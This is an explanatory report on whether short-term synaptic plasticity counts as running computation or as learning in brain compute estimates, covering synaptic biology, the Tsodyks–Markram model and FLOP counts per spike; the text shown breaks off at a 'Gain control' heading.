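# Short-term synaptic plasticity: does it count as the brain's running computation or as its learning?

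## Fast-changing synapses and the two budgets in brain compute estimates

Short-term synaptic plasticity is a change in the strength of the connection between two nerve cells that results from recent use of that connection and fades within milliseconds to minutes. Most connections in the brain show it in some form. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually have one budget for running the brain and another for its learning, and it remains unsettled which budget should include a change this brief.

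Suppose someone reads a phone number, puts the paper away and dials the number five seconds later. *Temporal Information* (Grover and Heintschel, 2026), a commentary on a theory of working memory, begins with a similar case. Working memory is the ability to hold and use a little information for seconds after its source has gone. While the person holds the number in mind, nerve cells fire, and at some of the connections between them the effect of each further signal grows or shrinks. Soon after the call, those connections are back where they started, and the person may well have forgotten the number. This looks like computation, because the person carried out a small task from beginning to end. It also roughly fits what people mean by learning, because experience altered connections in the brain and the alteration outlasted the experience. The connections change whether or not they are what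 holds the number, which is contested.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its fast signals. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and inputs from other neurons raise or lower it. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon, the cell's long output fibre. The axon branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where a very thin gap separates the sending (presynaptic) neuron from the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron.

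When a spike reaches the presynaptic terminal, it opens calcium channels there. *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity* (Hennig, 2013) estimates that calcium next to the release sites rises from about 30 nanomolar to 10–30 micromolar, a factor of several hundred. The calcium makes it likely that a vesicle, a small sac of neurotransmitter, will fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the neurons. At excitatory synapses in the human cortex, the neurotransmitter is mainly glutamate (*Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*). It drifts across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, opening ion channels that shift the neuron's voltage.

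A synapse's release probability, the chance that an arriving spike makes it release a packet of neurotransmitter, ranges from below 0.1 at some terminals to above 0.9 at others. Hennig models the amount released as this probability multiplied by the number of vesicles ready for release. A change in either factor can therefore alter the synapse's strength within milliseconds, without any rebuilding. Calcium left over from the last few spikes raises the probability, which briefly strengthens the synapse (facilitation). A run of spikes also uses up the ready vesicles faster than the terminal replaces them, which weakens the synapse (depression). Both can happen at the same synapse at once.

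The strength of a synapse is the size of the response that one presynaptic spike produces in the receiving neuron. Because neurotransmitter release is probabilistic, modellers use the expected size, which they usually represent as a single number called the synaptic weight.

### From milliseconds to years

Facilitation and depression are among the shortest-lived forms of synaptic plasticity. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, distinguishes short-term plasticity, which lasts from milliseconds to minutes, from long-term plasticity, which can last hours, days or years and which neuroscientists widely regard as the main physical basis of learning and memory. Reviews of particular synapses use finer categories. *Short-term plasticity and modulation of synaptic transmission* adds augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation, two slower kinds of strengthening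 that follow heavier use. *Understanding LTP in pain pathways* divides long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength, into stages based on whether the cell has to make new protein to sustain them.

| Change in the synapse | How long it lasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation and depression | Milliseconds to a few seconds | Grover and Heintschel |
| Augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation | Tens of seconds to minutes | *Short-term plasticity and modulation of synaptic transmission* |
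| Short-term potentiation | Less than half an hour | *Understanding LTP in pain pathways* |
| Early LTP, without new protein | Up to three hours | *Understanding LTP in pain pathways* |
| Late LTP, with new protein | More than three hours, up to the animal's lifetime | *Understanding LTP in pain pathways* |

Long-term experimental evidence supports the last row. In *Induction and Experience-Dependent Consolidation of Stable Long-Term Potentiation Lasting Months*, Abraham, Logan and colleagues (2002) stimulated part of the rat hippocampus with rapid electrical pulses and found that the synapses stayed stronger for months, in some cases for at least a year.

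The timescales of synaptic change have no obvious gap between short-term and long-term, and authors put the boundary in different places. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) describes short-term plasticity as lasting from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds and calls anything longer long-term. So a synapse that stays stronger for thirty seconds is long-term in his usage and short-term in Tyulmankov's. This section uses the wider definition of short-term, which includes changes lasting up to minutes.

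Short-term and long-term plasticity often differ in cause as well as duration. Facilitation and depression depend mostly on the sending neuron's recent activity. Long-term changes are typically Hebbian, meaning they depend on the activity of both the sending and the receiving neuron, which is part of why they seem suited to storing associations. There are exceptions to this pattern. *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* (2026) builds a model around a recently discovered form of plasticity that is both short-lived and associative.

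### Running a network and training it

The habit of keeping two budgets makes most sense for artificial neural networks. A unit in such a network takes the outputs x of the units that feed it, multiplies each by a weight w, adds up the products and passes the sum through some simple function φ:

yᵢ = φ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

To run the network is to work this out for every unit, with the weights as given. Machine-learning engineers call this inference. Training is whatever alters the weights. The simplest rule in the neuroscience literature, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, raises a weight in proportion to the activity on both sides of it:

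Δwᵢⱼ = η xⱼ yᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. Most artificial networks learn by a different rule, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, but the division of labour is the same. One calculation uses the weights and another changes them.

In current practice the two calculations also happen at different times. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods in AI, describes deep-learning training as entirely separate from inference, during which the weights stay fixed. *SoftModel* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes this arrangement as nearly universal. Because training ends before the network is put to use, engineers can measure the compute for each phase separately, and the amounts can differ enormously. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10 billion (1e10) arithmetic operations to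 classify one image, while its training took about 1e19, a billion times as many. Training includes a great deal of running, since the network has to produce an answer before it can be corrected, but it is still clear which operations belong to which phase.

A brain has no such moment when training stops. Even sleep does not seem to be a separate training phase. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, point to recent evidence that brains consolidate memories (make them durable) during waking life as well as sleep, in brief off-periods of individual cortical circuits while the rest of the brain stays active. Fast synaptic changes pose a more basic difficulty. *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity* (2026) notes that some synaptic processes change on timescales that overlap with neural activity, so a synapse has internal states and is more than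 a fixed coefficient. In the first equation above, w would need a time index even while the network was only running. Slower processes also continue during neural activity. *Plasticity-induced multistability on fast and slow timescales enables optimal information encoding* (2025) describes neural and synaptic processes that unfold over milliseconds, seconds, hours and days and affect one another throughout.

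The boundary between running computation and learning is hard to establish by measurement. Experimenters can now record thousands of neurons at once in a living animal, but Tyulmankov notes that tracking the strength of even a single synapse over time remains hard. Nobody can measure a brain's synaptic strengths before and after a phone call and count the difference as learning.

### Counting the brain's operations

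The most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power is Carlsmith's. He wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted evidence about when AI systems might match human abilities. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. This is a weaker question than asking for the smallest sufficient number, and it doesn't assume that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one, which leaves open whether a better design could use fewer.

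His preferred method goes through the brain's mechanisms and budgets for each:

Total budget = signaling + learning + other mechanisms (each in FLOP/s)

Standard neuron signaling covers what happens at a synapse when a spike arrives and how a neuron's inputs lead it to fire or stay quiet. Learning covers the changes that experience makes to these processes, from altered synapses to the growth of new cells, except those already counted under signaling. The remaining category includes hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith puts short-term plasticity under learning, though he concedes that this three-way division is not ideal.

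He calculates the synaptic part of the signaling budget by multiplying the number of spikes through synapses per second by the number of FLOPs each one requires. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse counts separately, so a single spike from a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses counts 5,000 times. Most estimates give a neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average. With about 1e11 neurons, the whole brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

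The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and several older estimates of brain computation took 100 as the average. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, which biases the recorded rates upward, and because spikes use a lot of energy. He relies on Peter Lennie's analysis of the brain's energy use, which put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that understate the energy each spike uses. Lennie calculated that an average of even 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith adopts a range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. If the true average were 10, which he regards as possible but less likely, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

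On this count, between 5e13 and 5e15 spikes pass through synapses during the five seconds of the phone call. That is an average of between half a spike and five spikes per synapse, but the spikes are unevenly distributed, and the synapses that change most during those seconds will tend to be the ones that receive a burst.

The simplest estimate allows one FLOP per spike, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. That gives 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission, but it leaves out complications such as short-term plasticity. If the weight depends on the last few spikes, the current weight has to be calculated before it can be added. Counting by spikes also assigns no FLOPs to a synapse between spikes. Carlsmith makes this assumption explicitly for simple models in which the weight stays constant between spikes, but a synapse recovering from depression changes during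 those intervals.

### Three places to put the cost

One view is that short-term plasticity is part of the running computation, because it acts on the same timescale as stimuli, neural computation and behaviour and, as Hennig argues, directly influences what a circuit computes. Another view, which Carlsmith's budget follows, is that it is learning, because it is one of the ways experience alters synapses. A third is that there is no natural line between computation and learning, since fast and slow processes in the brain interact. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the customary separation is partly due to the limits of experiments and models.

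Moving short-term synaptic plasticity from one term of Carlsmith's formula to another doesn't change the total, as long as everything is counted once. The classification matters when estimating the brain's running computation alone, for instance to compare the brain with an artificial network that has finished training. How much it matters doesn't depend on the meaning of the word "learning".

One question is whether tasks that last only seconds need short-term plasticity. Carlsmith observes that many tasks end before the slower mechanisms of learning take effect, so a budget for such a task can leave those mechanisms out. Short-term plasticity is too fast to be excluded on those grounds, but a task may still not depend on it. Suppose every synapse stayed at the strength it had when the person first read the phone number, while the neurons went on firing as usual. If continued firing carries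 the number through the delay, the person might still be able to dial it. If the altered synapses carry it, the number is lost, and a running budget without short-term plasticity is too small for the task. Tyulmankov notes that short-term plasticity can also filter the signals that pass through a synapse, so a brain without it might do worse even at tasks that involve no delay.

The estimate also depends on how much arithmetic the synaptic changes take. The number of spikes through synapses is already uncertain by a factor of a hundred. An update that takes a few operations per spike would therefore change the estimate of running computation by less than the choice of synapse count and firing rate does. But an update that had to run every millisecond at every synapse, whether or not a spike arrived, could far exceed the rest of the budget.

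## How facilitation and depression work, and what they cost to compute

Short-term plasticity involves calcium channels, several groups of vesicles, and proteins that respond to calcium at different speeds. The most widely used model reduces all of this to two variables per synapse, and updating them takes a few dozen arithmetic operations each time a spike arrives. That is enough only if the two variables capture enough of the biology.

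### From calcium to release

The calcium that enters the presynaptic terminal during a spike stays highly concentrated beside the open channels for only a fraction of a millisecond. According to Hennig, release rises with this concentration to a power of three to four, so doubling the calcium would multiply release by eight to sixteen, at least until release nears its maximum. The calcium sensors that trigger release belong to a family of proteins called synaptotagmins. Kotzadimitriou, Langley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synaptotagmin-7 is required for synchronous but not asynchronous facilitation of glutamate release* that the fast sensors bind calcium only weakly. These sensors respond almost only to the high concentration near an open channel, which keeps most release within milliseconds of the spike.

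The distance between the channels and the vesicles matters too. *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors* (Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues, 2026) compared synapses between the same types of pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, in the mouse prefrontal cortex (higher cognitive functions) and primary somatosensory cortex (early sensory processing). The study used EGTA, a chemical that binds calcium too slowly to catch it over very short distances. EGTA cut transmission between prefrontal neurons by about a third and had no significant effect in the somatosensory cortex, so calcium probably has further to travel at the prefrontal synapses. When two spikes came 20 milliseconds apart, the second response was typically 18% larger than the first in the prefrontal cortex and 22% smaller in the somatosensory cortex. Knowing which types of neuron a synapse connects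 is therefore not enough to tell whether it will facilitate or depress.

A spike sometimes releases no transmitter. In the same recordings, a single spike typically failed to produce a response 16% of the time in the prefrontal cortex and almost never in the somatosensory cortex. The release probability at each site was similar, about 0.5 and 0.66 respectively, but a prefrontal connection had only about two release sites and a somatosensory one about eight. At those probabilities, both prefrontal sites would fail on a quarter of spikes, and all eight somatosensory sites would fail on about two in ten thousand.

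### Depletion and refilling

Only a few of a terminal's vesicles sit docked at release sites on the membrane, ready to fuse. Hennig traces the first formal model of depression to Liley and North, who studied the junction between nerve and muscle in rats before anyone had discovered synaptic vesicles. In their model, each spike releases a fraction p of the transmitter that is ready. The shortfall then shrinks with a time constant τ, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. At a steady rate of ν spikes per second, the ready fraction settles at

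n = 1 / (1 + pντ)

With p = 0.5 and τ = 1 second, ten spikes per second leave a sixth of the supply ready, and twenty leave an eleventh. Doubling the rate therefore cuts the release per spike by about half, so the total released per second barely changes. A synapse like this transmits a sudden change in firing rate much better than a steady rate.

Many real synapses depress less at high rates than the formula predicts. According to Hennig, one reason is that refilling speeds up after intense activity through a process that depends on calcium. At low rates, some synapses depress more than predicted. In *Synaptic vesicle undocking induces low-frequency depression*, Silva, Trigo and colleagues (2026) counted the vesicles released at individual synapses in slices of mouse cerebellum. At two spikes per second, release fell to about 70% of its starting level, although refilling should easily have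 kept up. The fall did not depend on how many vesicles the synapse had just released. When they then delivered a burst at 100 spikes per second, release was back to normal by the second spike.

The proposed explanation is that vesicles move away from the docking sites hundreds of milliseconds after a spike, and a burst of spikes docks them again within a few milliseconds. Most of these experiments used about twice the normal calcium concentration. The effect still appeared at a near-normal concentration, but with one spike every two seconds. A synapse can therefore be weak even when it has plenty of vesicles, which a model based purely on depletion doesn't capture.

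### Leftover calcium and synaptotagmin 7

Calcium soon spreads from the channels through the terminal. In Bornschein and colleagues' prefrontal recordings, one spike raised the average calcium concentration in a terminal by about 280 nanomolar, and the slower part of the decline had a time constant of 91 milliseconds. The oldest explanation of facilitation is that this leftover calcium adds to what the next spike lets in. Release depends so steeply on calcium that a small addition might seem enough to cause facilitation.

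*A theory of synaptic transmission* calculates that leftover calcium at the measured levels would make the second of two responses at most about 2% larger than the first, which is far too little to explain why some synapses double their response over a train of spikes. Facilitation also outlasts the leftover calcium at several synapses, according to *Translating neuronal activity at the synapse*. Calcium channels may explain some of the gap, as *Dynamic Factors for Transmitter Release at Small Presynaptic Boutons* describes a common type that lets in more calcium after recent use. A sensor that responds to low calcium concentrations and lets go of calcium slowly may also contribute.

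Synaptotagmin 7 has both properties, and *The calcium sensor synaptotagmin 7 is required for synaptic facilitation* (2016) made it the leading candidate. Kotzadimitriou and colleagues tested its role in cultured mouse cortical neurons, using a fluorescent protein that lights up when it binds glutamate, which let them watch dozens of terminals on a single axon at once. Removing synaptotagmin 7 did not change the total response to a first spike. The response to a second spike 50 milliseconds later was typically 83% of the first in normal neurons and 56% in neurons without it.

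Both figures are below 100% because depletion hides facilitation. The researchers therefore also looked at trials in which the first spike had released nothing, so no vesicle was missing when the second arrived. Without synaptotagmin 7, the prompt release that follows a spike no longer facilitated, but delayed release, which made up less than 4% of the total at the first spike, still did.

The protein's role there is less certain. It may make docked vesicles more likely to fuse, or it may help replace vesicles that have already fused. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptotagmin 7 functions as a Ca2+-sensor for synaptic vesicle replenishment*, found that it is critical for the calcium-dependent part of replacing them. *Synaptotagmin 7 is targeted to the axonal plasma membrane through γ-secretase processing* reports that in mouse neurons without the protein, fewer vesicles dock after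 a stimulus and depleted terminals recover poorly. Not every synapse needs the protein to facilitate. *Drosophila Synaptotagmin 7 negatively regulates synaptic vesicle release and replenishment* reports that fruit fly synapses without it still facilitated strongly, with the ratio of the second response to the first only 22–31% lower.

### Strengthening that lasts longer

Authors disagree about how long augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation, the slower kinds of strengthening, each last. *Dlg Is Required for Short-Term Memory and Interacts with NMDAR* gives 1 to 10 seconds for augmentation and 30 seconds to minutes for post-tetanic potentiation. Fioravante and Regehr (2011), in *Short-term forms of presynaptic plasticity*, say depression lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds, which overlaps with both.

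Cheng, Song and Augustine (2018), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Short-Term Plasticity*, separated augmentation from potentiation by how fast each one faded. They stimulated neurons with trains of spikes and counted the small responses that occur when single vesicles fuse without a spike. The frequency of these responses jumped and then declined in two phases. Augmentation, which faded faster, had raised the frequency 9.3-fold, and potentiation had raised it 2.4-fold. In neurons that lacked all three synapsins, proteins that bind to vesicles, augmentation was 83% smaller. These figures describe spontaneous release, and the response to a spike may not grow by the same factor.

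For a task like remembering a phone number for five seconds, augmentation may matter more than facilitation in the narrow sense, which lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. Modellers often call both "facilitation".

### Overfilled release sites in the rat prefrontal cortex

The dispute over synaptotagmin 7 bears on working memory because the prefrontal cortex helps support it. In *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the synapses that pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the rat prefrontal cortex form with one another and with nearby inhibitory neurons. Before the rats were born, they put the gene for a light-sensitive ion channel into 10–20% of these pyramidal neurons. Weeks after birth, they cut brain slices, triggered spikes in the modified axons with small spots of light, and recorded the responses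 in unmodified cells. Each train had 20 spikes at 5, 10, 20 or 40 per second, to cover the rates at which such neurons fire when animals do working-memory tasks.

At up to 20 spikes per second, responses grew gradually to about twice their initial size. At 40 per second, the second response was much smaller than the first, but within a few spikes the responses climbed above their starting level. Researchers had hardly ever seen this pattern in the brain.

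To explain this, Shin and colleagues split the release probability into the chance that a release site holds a ready vesicle and the chance that a ready vesicle fuses when a spike arrives. In most models of facilitation, the chance of fusion rises, but here it was already almost as high as it could be. With EGTA in the slice to slow refilling, a second spike 25 milliseconds after the first produced a response only 19% as large, so the first spike must have used up at least 81% of the ready vesicles. If fusion were still far from certain, nearly doubling the calcium around the slice should have more than tripled the response, but the response rose by 23%, which was not statistically significant.

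From how responses varied between trials, the researchers estimated that each connection had about five release sites, but that only 30% of them held a ready vesicle at rest. During a train of spikes, as many as 60% did, which they call overfilling because it exceeds the resting level. This explains the odd sequence at 40 spikes per second. The first spike empties nearly every filled site, and refilling takes several more spikes to speed up and overshoot.

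The team then used a short piece of RNA to reduce synaptotagmin 7 in the pyramidal neurons, a technique called knockdown. The response to a single spike stayed the same, but facilitation and augmentation disappeared at every rate tested. After three rapid spikes, normal synapses recovered within 100 milliseconds, while knockdown synapses took 5 seconds. Facilitation returned when the team added a form of the protein that the RNA could not block, so the reduction in synaptotagmin 7 very probably caused facilitation to disappear.

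They tested for an effect on behaviour with trace fear conditioning, in which a rat hears a tone and, after an empty interval, experiences something unpleasant, so it has to connect two events that do not overlap in time. Ten control rats and eleven knockdown rats froze to a similar degree during training. The next day, when the tone played alone in a different setting, the knockdown rats froze significantly less than the controls in the first four trials, and they also froze less the day after. The two groups moved and explored similarly in other tests, so general anxiety or sluggishness is unlikely to explain the difference.

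Short-lived changes in prefrontal synapses may thus help to form a memory that lasts for days. But besides removing facilitation, the knockdown slowed refilling fifty-fold and reduced the estimated number of release sites from about five to between three and four. It also began before birth, so the circuit may have developed differently. The evidence about neural activity comes from c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. It was scarcer overall in the prefrontal cortex of the knockdown rats, though the modified neurons were more active than their counterparts in the control rats. Measurements of c-Fos cannot show which neurons fired between the tone and the unpleasant event. Shin and colleagues also allow that the deficit might come from weaker signals to a loop between the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, rather than from the connections among the upper-layer neurons.

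### The Tsodyks–Markram model

Most modellers do not represent release sites or calcium sensors one by one. They use a model that carries the names of the neuroscientists Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, in which each synapse has two variables:

- u is the fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases. It plays the part of the release probability.
- x is the fraction of the transmitter that is available, from 0 to 1.

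Three constants describe the type of synapse. U is the resting value of u and also sets how far each spike raises it. τF is the time constant with which facilitation fades, and τD is the time constant with which the supply recovers. Between spikes, both variables drift back towards their resting values:

du/dt = (U − u) / τF

dx/dt = (1 − x) / τD

When a spike arrives, three things happen in order:

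1. u rises by U(1 − u).
2. The synapse releases r = u × x, using the new value of u.
3. x falls by r.

The receiving neuron's response is r times a weight w, the fixed strength that long-term plasticity would change. Facilitation is a rise in u, and depression is a fall in x.

As an example, a synapse with U = 0.2, τF = 1.5 seconds and τD = 0.2 seconds has u = 0.2 and x = 1 at rest. The first spike raises u to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the synapse releases 0.36 and x drops to 0.64. Over the 50 milliseconds before the next spike, u decays slightly and x recovers to 0.72. The table shows how this synapse responds to ten spikes at 20 per second and then to a single probe spike half a second later. For contrast, it also shows a depressing synapse, with U raised to 0.5 and the two time constants swapped.

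| Spike | u, facilitating | x before the spike, facilitating | Release, facilitating | u, depressing | x before the spike, depressing | Release, depressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2nd | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 5th | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10th | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Probe | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

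Even the facilitating synapse releases less and less during the burst, because its supply runs down faster than u rises. The strengthening appears only after a pause. Half a second later, the supply has almost recovered while u is still far above its resting value, so the probe triggers a release of 0.68, nearly twice the 0.36 of a rested synapse. After a five-second pause, the release would be only about 5% above the rested value. In the depressing synapse, the same burst reduces the response to the probe from 0.75 at rest to 0.22. In both synapses, the response depends on the burst half a second earlier, and a network could use that dependence to store a memory.

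The result depends on the version of the model and, even more, on τF. In Hennig's version, release depends on the value of u just before it jumps. With a jump of the same size, the probe then releases 0.62, compared with 0.20 at rest. That is a threefold increase, whereas the version above gives less than twofold. Hennig gives tens of milliseconds as typical for facilitation. With τF at 50 milliseconds, the probe in the version above would release 0.34, slightly less than a rested synapse. A time constant of 1.5 seconds is in the range of augmentation.

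The model fits a wide variety of synapses. In a survey of medial prefrontal cortex cells that Hennig cites, it could match many mixtures of facilitation and depression. It does not match the mechanism that Shin and colleagues propose, in which synapses strengthen because the supply of ready vesicles rises above its resting level. In the model, x is already at its maximum in a rested synapse. The model also does not account for the low-frequency depression in the cerebellum, since x falls only when the synapse releases transmitter.

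### Counting the operations

The equations between spikes have an exact solution. After an interval of Δ seconds without a spike,

u(Δ) = U + (u₀ − U) e^(−Δ/τF)

x(Δ) = 1 + (x₀ − 1) e^(−Δ/τD)

where u₀ and x₀ are the values just after the last spike. A program can therefore ignore a synapse until the next spike arrives and then bring both variables up to date in one step. This is event-driven counting. It is legitimate because, as Hennig notes, the release probability is close to zero except when a spike arrives, so it is usually sufficient to update the variables once per spike.

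The following operation count was worked out from the equations for this report and is not a published figure. It assumes ten basic operations for each exponential.

| Step when a spike arrives | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Find the time since the last spike | 1 |
| Work out the two exponentials and their arguments | 22 |
| Bring u and x up to date | 6 |
| Raise u | 3 |
| Find the release and subtract it from x | 2 |
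| Multiply the release by the weight | 1 |
| Total | 35 |

Adding the result to the receiving neuron's voltage takes one more FLOP, the one already included in the simplest estimate. The exponentials account for more than half of the total. If the program looks them up in a table of precomputed values, 15 FLOPs remain. The exact figure depends on the programmer's choices, but a figure between 10 and 50 is hard to avoid if each synapse has its own u and x and the program updates them separately.

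The alternative is time-step counting, in which the program moves every synapse towards rest at short, regular intervals. Each step takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for both u and x, or six FLOPs in total. With a step of one millisecond, that makes 6,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, plus six for each spike. At one spike per second, the event-driven method needs 35 FLOPs, about 170 times fewer. At 0.1 spikes per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range for the average neuron, it needs about 1,700 times fewer. A synapse would have to receive just over 200 spikes per second before stepping took fewer FLOPs than the event-driven method.

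The 6,000 therefore comes from the method of calculation, and the Tsodyks–Markram model doesn't require it. Even a program that steps through time could use longer steps, since the variables change over hundreds of milliseconds. A step of 10 milliseconds would cut the figure to 600. Stepping is harder to avoid when something acts on the synapse continuously and the equations have no exact solution. Shin and colleagues' model of their rat synapses is closer to this case. Several calcium ions bind to synaptotagmin 7 one after another while the calcium concentration rises and falls, and the refilling rate depends on how much of the protein is fully bound.

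Some extra biological detail takes far less computation than stepping every millisecond. Hennig describes a model in which each spike temporarily speeds up refilling, which requires a third variable with its own time constant. The equations still have an exact solution between spikes, and by the same count the third variable adds about 19 FLOPs, for a total of 54. Low-frequency depression would presumably need another variable or two. Such additions might double or triple the FLOPs per spike.

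### Sharing the work along an axon

The count could also fall well below 35. One spike travels down the axon to thousands of synapses, and if they all follow the same rules and start from rest, they all have the same u and x, so a program can compute the release once for the whole axon. *Versatile networks of simulated spiking neurons displaying winner-take-all behavior* does this, with a single plasticity factor for each sending neuron. For an axon with 5,000 synapses, each synapse then needs only two FLOPs of its own, to multiply by the weight and add the result to the voltage. The other 34 FLOPs, spread over 5,000 synapses, add less than a hundredth of a FLOP each.

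Real axons do not behave so uniformly. In Shin and colleagues' recordings, the same kind of pyramidal neuron produced stronger facilitation at synapses onto other pyramidal neurons than onto inhibitory neurons. Including this difference takes little extra computation, since a program could keep one u and one x for each type of target and still share them among hundreds or thousands of synapses. Kotzadimitriou and colleagues found that terminals on a single axon differed widely in how much transmitter they released and in whether they facilitated or depressed, which is more of an obstacle to sharing.

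If an axon's terminals differ in U but have the same time constants, the program can still calculate the two exponentials once for all of them, because the time since the last spike is nearly the same at every synapse on the axon. Each synapse then needs 12 FLOPs of its own. If the time constants also differ, each synapse needs the full 35 FLOPs, or 15 with tables.

Random release also makes sharing harder. The product u × x is an average, but a connection with five release sites releases a whole number of vesicles, from none to five. Two synapses on the same axon that start in the same state can release different numbers at the first spike, and their supplies then differ. Hennig advises modellers to track whole vesicles when a synapse has only a few and the randomness matters. If generating a random number takes ten FLOPs and each of five sites needs one, that adds 50 FLOPs per spike. Other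 methods may need fewer operations. *Neural information processing with dynamical synapses*, a collection edited by Wu, Wong and Tsodyks (2014), includes a paper by McDonnell, Mohan and Stricker on efficient algorithms for this kind of simulation.

Matching the brain's performance may not require any of this variety. A neuron adds up inputs from thousands of synapses, and much of the randomness could cancel out in the sum. Differences between terminals might help the circuit, or they might be imprecision that it tolerates. Finding out would require testing how well a network with simplified synapses performs its tasks, which recordings from single synapses cannot show. Until someone shows that the simplifications work, 15 to 35 FLOPs per spike through a synapse is a reasonable allowance. If sharing turns out to be harmless, the figure drops to about 2.

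### Memory

Simulating short-term plasticity takes more memory as well as more arithmetic. A synapse with a fixed strength needs one stored number, its weight. A synapse with its own u and x needs three, or six if U, τF and τD also vary from synapse to synapse. Storing the time of the last spike adds very little, because all the synapses on an axon can share it. The extra numbers also increase the traffic between memory and processor. When a spike arrives, the program only reads the weight for a fixed synapse, but for a plastic one it must also read u and x and write both back.

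FLOP/s estimates leave all of this out. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, though he acknowledges that they are often the tighter limit in brain modelling. He cites Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. Storing a u and an x for every synapse, each the same size as the weight, would triple the requirement. Regenerating u and x would also be harder than regenerating the anatomy, because they depend on recent activity too. The program would have to keep the last few seconds of each axon's spikes and replay them, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. If the model included random release, the program would also have to reproduce every chance outcome.

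## The view that these changes are part of the running computation

A spoken word lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and synapses in the listener's brain facilitate and depress before the word ends. Spikes from the first syllable change u and x, the two variables of the Tsodyks–Markram model, so spikes from the second syllable reach synapses whose strength has changed. These changes require no reward or error signal. After enough time without spikes, both variables return to their resting values.

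On this view, u and x are the same kind of quantity as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. In the simplest model of a neuron, each incoming spike makes the voltage V jump, and between spikes it drifts back to rest:

dV/dt = (V_rest − V) / τm

Between spikes, the equation for u has the same form as the equation for membrane voltage, with U in place of V_rest and τF in place of τm. Like u, the voltage depends on past input and affects the response to the next input, yet a change in voltage is not usually called learning. Engineers call such a quantity a state variable because it changes as the system runs, and they call the constants in the rules for changing it parameters. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, u and x are state variables, while U, the two time constants and the weight w are parameters. Learning would then be a change in the parameters. Maass and Zador (1998) make a similar distinction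 in their synapse model, where facilitation and depletion are "internal variables".

### Networks that learn and run separately

Natschläger, Maass and Zador (2001), in *Efficient temporal processing with biologically realistic dynamic synapses*, built a network in which the synapses hold the only memory. It had one input, ten intermediate units and one output, and signals travelled only forward. Each unit responded just to what it was receiving at that moment. The task was to reproduce a quadratic filter, whose output depends on products of recent inputs:

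Q(t) = Σₖ Σₗ hₖₗ x(t−k) x(t−l)

With fixed synapses, such a network could not follow the filter, because its output would depend only on the present input. After training, the network with facilitating and depressing synapses followed the filter closely. On a benchmark from earlier work, it did about as well with 80 adjustable parameters as another network did with 130.

Training adjusted the synapses' parameters, including their weights and the counterpart of U. After training, these parameters stayed fixed, but the release variable still changed at every time step. A count of the operations needed to run the trained network would have to include those changes.

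Nakamura and Katori (2026), in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model*, separated learning from the plastic synapses even more. Their simulated networks had to remember a goal through a delay and then choose a series of moves towards it. Training changed only the output weights, while the weights of the connections among the internal units stayed fixed. Across 100 randomly wired networks, the success rate under noise averaged 89.2% with short-term plasticity and 49.5% without it. In the absence of noise, the averages were 91.8% and 75.8%.

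The designers of these models chose where learning would happen, but some evidence suggests that real synapses have a similar division. O'Donovan and Rinzel (1997) describe an experiment in which Markram and Tsodyks induced long-term potentiation between pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex. Afterwards, the first response in a train of spikes was larger, but the responses declined faster. At rates above about 20 to 30 spikes per second, they settled at the same level as before. An increase in U would have this effect, since a synapse that releases more at first also runs down sooner. The lasting change would then have altered a parameter that governs the brief ones. This may not hold everywhere, as Natschläger and colleagues note that long-term potentiation does not seem to alter short-term dynamics in the hippocampus.

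### Gain control

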